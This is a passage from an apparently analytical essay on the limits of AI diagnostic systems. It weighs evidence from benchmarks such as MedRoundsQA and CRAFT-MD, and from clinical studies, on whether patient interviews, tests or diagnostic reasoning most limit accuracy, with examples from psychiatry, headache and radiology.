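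However, longer interviews have not reliably produced better diagnoses. Accuracy in MedRoundsQA levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, and when AMIE's list of diagnoses was wrong, further questions didn't improve it. A longer interview also doesn't make a patient honest. *Dr AI will see you now*, Dworkin's 2025 review of Charlotte Blease's book *Dr Bot*, disputes Blease's claim that patients reveal more to AI. Dworkin, an anaesthesiologist, describes a patient who denied recent cocaine use and admitted it only after hearing that a lie could kill him. A chatbot could give the same warning, but it would first have to suspect that the patient was lying. Blease's claim could still be true, because this patient was lying to a doctor and might have told a machine the truth.

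Tests can replace some questions, and sensors can help date an illness. Chen and colleagues studied which kinds of new information were associated with RaDaR's diagnosis changing from wrong to right between visits in 113 patients with rare diseases. Each additional scan or procedure was associated with 15% higher odds of a correction, while no other kind of information had a significant association. But 96% of these patients had already seen doctors elsewhere, and their symptoms had started more than three years earlier on average. By then, they may have had little new to report, which would make tests look more important than they are at a first visit.

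Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that tests can't replace the narrative. At one Beijing hospital, RaDaR's accuracy fell from 66.9% with patients' full records to 35.1% with only a coded list of symptoms. The full records may also have contained test results, so the loss of patients' accounts may explain only some of that drop. Doctors also choose tests according to what the patient tells them. In Hampton and colleagues' clinic, laboratory tests led to a diagnosis in only one of the six patients the physician could not diagnose from the history and examination.

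The most serious objection is that the loss comes from interface design rather than from missing data. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but did worse than a Google search when volunteers used them. It attributes this to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. If so, the chatbots had the medical knowledge, and an interface that asked better follow-up questions might have elicited the missing facts.

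Some of the evidence supports this. GPT-3.5 did better in MediQ when researchers just tidied its interviews into paragraphs. The abdominal test also shows an 18-point loss with no patient to interview, so part of the apparent problem with histories may be a general weakness in deciding what to ask for. But in CRAFT-MD, similar tidying barely helped GPT-4, because most of the missing facts had never come up. Better questions might have brought out many of them, though no interface can bring out a fact the patient has never noticed, such as the slow changes in the man with undiagnosed acromegaly.

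### Hardest to collect or most limiting

Data that are hard to collect may not limit diagnosis very much. Physical examination does almost as badly as the history on the four tests, yet it was useful in only seven of Hampton's 80 patients. To find out which problem limits diagnosis most, researchers would have to solve each one in turn for the same patients and measure how much accuracy improved, which none of these studies did.

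The closest evidence comes from tests that compare models on the same cases with and without an interview. In MedRoundsQA, Kimi-K2.5 diagnosed 72% of cases from the full record and 42% by interviewing. Interviewing therefore lowered its accuracy by 30 points, and it missed 28% of cases even with the full record. In CRAFT-MD, without multiple-choice options, interviewing lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 22 points, and the model missed 51% of cases even with the whole vignette. Weak diagnosis thus caused far more errors than missing facts in CRAFT-MD, the older test, while the two were about equal in MedRoundsQA. If models continue to improve faster at written cases than at interviews, the interview will become the larger obstacle. These figures probably underestimate the problem with real patients, because the simulated patients didn't misremember anything.

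The ranking also depends on the specialty. No blood test or scan confirms depression, so a psychiatrist's diagnosis rests on what the patient says and does, and sometimes on what relatives report. The patient's account is therefore both the data for the diagnosis and much of the evidence for checking it. The doctor in the Sensible Medicine essay deals with VG's exaggerations by seeing VG in person and gathering physical findings, but a psychiatrist has few physical findings to rely on. History-taking is probably both the hardest and the most limiting data problem in psychiatry, but the trials offer the least help here because the AMIE and PreA studies both excluded mental health problems.

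Headache is similar. Doctors diagnose migraine from the patient's description of the attacks, including how long they last and whether they come with nausea or sensitivity to light. They use scans mainly to rule out other causes. Some of the data are easier to collect than in psychiatry, because a patient can keep a diary and record each headache on the day, before confusing it with other attacks.

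In radiology, the image is the main evidence, and the history may be a single line on the request form. Rafferty and Rajan give an example in which the referring clinician mentioned lymphoma and a new fever and asked whether the patient had pneumonia. The radiologist reported nothing to suggest it, but the software that labelled the image for a public dataset missed the negation and marked the image as pneumonia. A longer interview would not have prevented that error, and a model trained on the image would have learned from the wrong label.
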